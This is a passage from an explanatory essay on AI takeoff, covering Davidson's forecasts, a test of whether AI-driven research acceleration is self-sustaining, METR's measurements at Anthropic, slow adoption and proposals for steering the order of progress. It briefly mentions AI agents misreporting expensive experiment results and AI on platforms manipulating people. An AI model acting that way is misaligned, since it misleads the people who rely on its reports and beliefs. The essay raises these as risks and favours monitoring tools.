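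Takeoff in the narrower sense starts only after this run-up, when AI reaches human level. Davidson thought AI would probably go from there to far surpassing people in less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. But his median estimate for the run-up was three years, and the order of progress would be most visible during that time, when AI can do some kinds of work and not others.

He stressed that the figures weren't robust, since they depend heavily on how much computing power AGI requires. When he cut his central estimate of that requirement by a factor of 100,000, the chance of going from 20% to 100% within a year rose from 25% to 40%. In 2023 he thought AGI was unlikely by 2030. By his reasoning, anyone who now expects it sooner because it seems easier to build should also expect a faster takeoff.

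### The limits that takeoff would require AI to overcome

An AI company could automate much of its own research even if every hospital kept its records closed, because an agent that makes a training program run faster needs the code, some chips and a way to measure the result.

In their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The narrow ones can accelerate on their own, so AI might solve famous problems in mathematics while improving slowly at messier work.

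There is some evidence of such a split. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that by March 2026 public models could complete, with 50% success, some coding tasks lasting between a month and several years that are easy to check and need no new ideas. The estimated horizon was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. A model can write its own tests for such work and keep improving the program until it passes, so it can recover from most mistakes, including hallucinations.

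Redwood Research acknowledges that most AI research isn't this easy to check. A fast version of an exactly specified experiment is easy to check, but tuning a full-scale training run isn't, because every test of a change takes a great deal of computing power. Other work requires judgment about which idea to try or what a result means. In one trial on a research task that people had already optimised heavily, the AI made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. The researcher expected these coding skills alone to speed up AI research moderately until something else held it back, but still raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

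Some hallucinations would matter even inside an AI company. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If an agent misreports the result of an expensive experiment, others may build on the error for weeks. A company would therefore need agents to report their own work truthfully before it could let them work unsupervised, though they wouldn't need to recall obscure facts such as people's birthdays.

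Takeoff probably requires AI to do multistep work on code reliably and report its results honestly, but it could begin with almost no progress on access to data. This weakens the claim that all the limits would be overcome together. AI researchers might solve a technical problem in a week, but they would still need a hospital's consent to use its data.

### Experiments, compute and data

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, ten times as many ideas won't let it run more experiments, although better judgment could help it choose better ones.

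Nobody knows how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to measure this at AI companies as inconclusive. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that companies might find ways around both the cost of experiments and the months needed to train a new model. OpenAI's staff seem to regard agents as at least a partial substitute for chips. When OpenAI asked them how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%.

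Progress can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and even making that process free would save only another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt.

A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows how hard later gains can be. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and each further 1% took people roughly 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR let six AI models continue from a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps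 with an apple harvest but so far reaches only the low-hanging fruit.

A shortage of data could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Better filtering probably gives a one-off gain, but AI might help design practice environments for training its successors. Real-world data are harder to produce on demand. A model can generate a million coding exercises overnight, but data on how a hospital ward copes with a flu season take a winter to collect. A shortage of real-world data would therefore hold back AI in hospitals far more than in AI research.

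In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote the paper say the evidence for any of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if better software alone isn't enough for very fast progress, progress could start gradually and still become very fast. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a feedback loop in software alone from one that also includes chip design and one that includes software, chip design and chip production. They expect the last two to start more slowly. If a company has to wait for new factories, everyone else has more time to adopt the AI capabilities that already work.

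### Evidence on feedback from 2026

In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough test of whether a software takeoff has begun. They ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or training compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

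The calculation has three steps.

1. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, models gain about 6.5 points on the index.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. Each proportional increase in effort therefore seems to produce an equal increase in efficiency.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to raise research effort by at least 2.7 times. That works out at about 15% per point.

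Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Even if AI gave them no help in February 2025, their productivity grew by only about 9% with each point, so the acceleration wasn't yet self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also covers only people's work, which is one input to research. If salaries are a third of research spending and nothing else improves, a fourfold gain in people's work raises total effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But they expect the gain per point to keep rising, because each extra point helps researchers more once AI is good enough to be useful to them.

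The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The estimates the paper cites range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold, partly because they also cover different stages of training. The table repeats the calculation for four of these estimates, still assuming research effort grows threefold a year.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Gain needed per point |
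|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the figure is tenfold, the threshold falls below the estimated 9%, and the conclusion reverses. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The paper's results therefore can't show whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, and the two economists in METR's note call the calibration very loose.

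The speed of progress also won't show whether AI improvements are amplifying one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection causes more than one new one. In that model, improvements can start to amplify one another before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without any amplification.

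The best measurement of actual acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use in research, and gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR had access to unpublished results and interviewed staff, so this is better evidence than a company's own announcement. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to the public, and the index covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

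Staff estimates are much weaker evidence. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A 12-fold gain over 16 points happens to be almost exactly what the 15% threshold requires, but 12 was the highest answer, and the polls concerned a later model, which presumably scores higher on the index. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic survey more people, reframe the questions and offer more finely graded answers.

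Developers' other figures mostly measure activity. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI said its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up 62% in a month. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's measures of research activity don't by themselves show faster scientific progress. The success rates are also uneven, at 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

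We can reasonably conclude that AI is speeding up its own development, perhaps substantially, and that nobody has shown a runaway process. Whether this changes the order of progress depends largely on what speeds up. If all progress doubles in speed, a tool that was due 36 months before takeoff arrives 18 months before it, and the order stays the same. If only checkable coding speeds up, takeoff comes sooner but lawyers and regulators still work at their usual pace, so access to medical records could arrive after takeoff instead of before it.

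### Slow adoption

Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do over 95% in about three years, but that it would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to doing over 95%, even if it did what its developers intended. He expected this delay because new technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth noticeably, workers resist being replaced, and people would be cautious about handing over decisions.

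Recent evidence mostly fits his view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

More capable AI could shorten the delay by doing the work of adoption itself. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests that a firm could sign a contract one day, and the next day the AI could begin connecting itself to the firm's systems and have a plan for training the staff. The same post calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer delay. An AI can fill in an application for approval in seconds but still has to wait for the regulator's answer.

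Companies may also hold back their best systems. Davidson thought a developer might prefer to use a new model for its own research instead of selling it. In a fast takeoff, the developer would then have excellent tools while governments and newspapers relied on last year's. Slow adoption therefore strengthens the case for giving people useful tools early, even if AI could later build better ones in days.

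### Changing the order on purpose

Forethought suggests that people could change the order of progress by investing more in some technologies than others, or by speeding up or slowing down their adoption. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous and would like superintelligent AI to arrive only after tools that help people understand events and coordinate. It recommends favouring applications that contribute little to building superintelligent AI.

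That condition is hard to meet. A method that makes a fact-checker more truthful may also make research agents more dependable, and a successful product brings in money for more chips. Suppose the funding in the earlier example makes the tool reliable six months sooner but also brings takeoff forward by two months. In the fast case, people get seven months of use instead of nine. Any other tool that would have been ready three months before takeoff now has only one month. A project like this could easily do more harm than good, even though the tool works as hoped.

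Extra funding may also change little, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to reduce hallucination. A charity's few million dollars might bring forward the date when hallucination is overcome by only days. The money would achieve more if spent on things that companies have little reason to pay for. For instance, a free, machine-readable database of court judgments would make legal claims much easier to check and would hardly help anyone train a more capable model.

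Widespread trust in a tool creates risks. If every newspaper uses the same fact-checker, any systematic error it makes will appear in all of them, and whoever controls it can influence what people believe. Forethought recognises that AI built into platforms could manipulate people, and proposes finding ways to measure which tools deserve trust. That work should come before campaigning for people to adopt them.

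Delaying takeoff by six months would give people as much extra time with the fact-checker as finishing the fact-checker six months sooner. The delay would also add six months for every other tool, so nobody would have to guess which one will matter. But competing companies and countries would have to agree to the delay, whereas a single funder can pay for a database.

Forethought also proposes improving how an early change turns out without trying to move its date. For example, lawmakers could decide who is liable for an agent's costly mistakes before agents become common. Building tools to monitor AI systems is another good option. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that securing and monitoring AI will matter much more if systems can build their own successors. Monitoring tools would be useful on all three of Forethought's paths, so people can start work on them without knowing which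 path they are on. However, these tools could bring takeoff closer if they make companies more willing to let agents work unsupervised.
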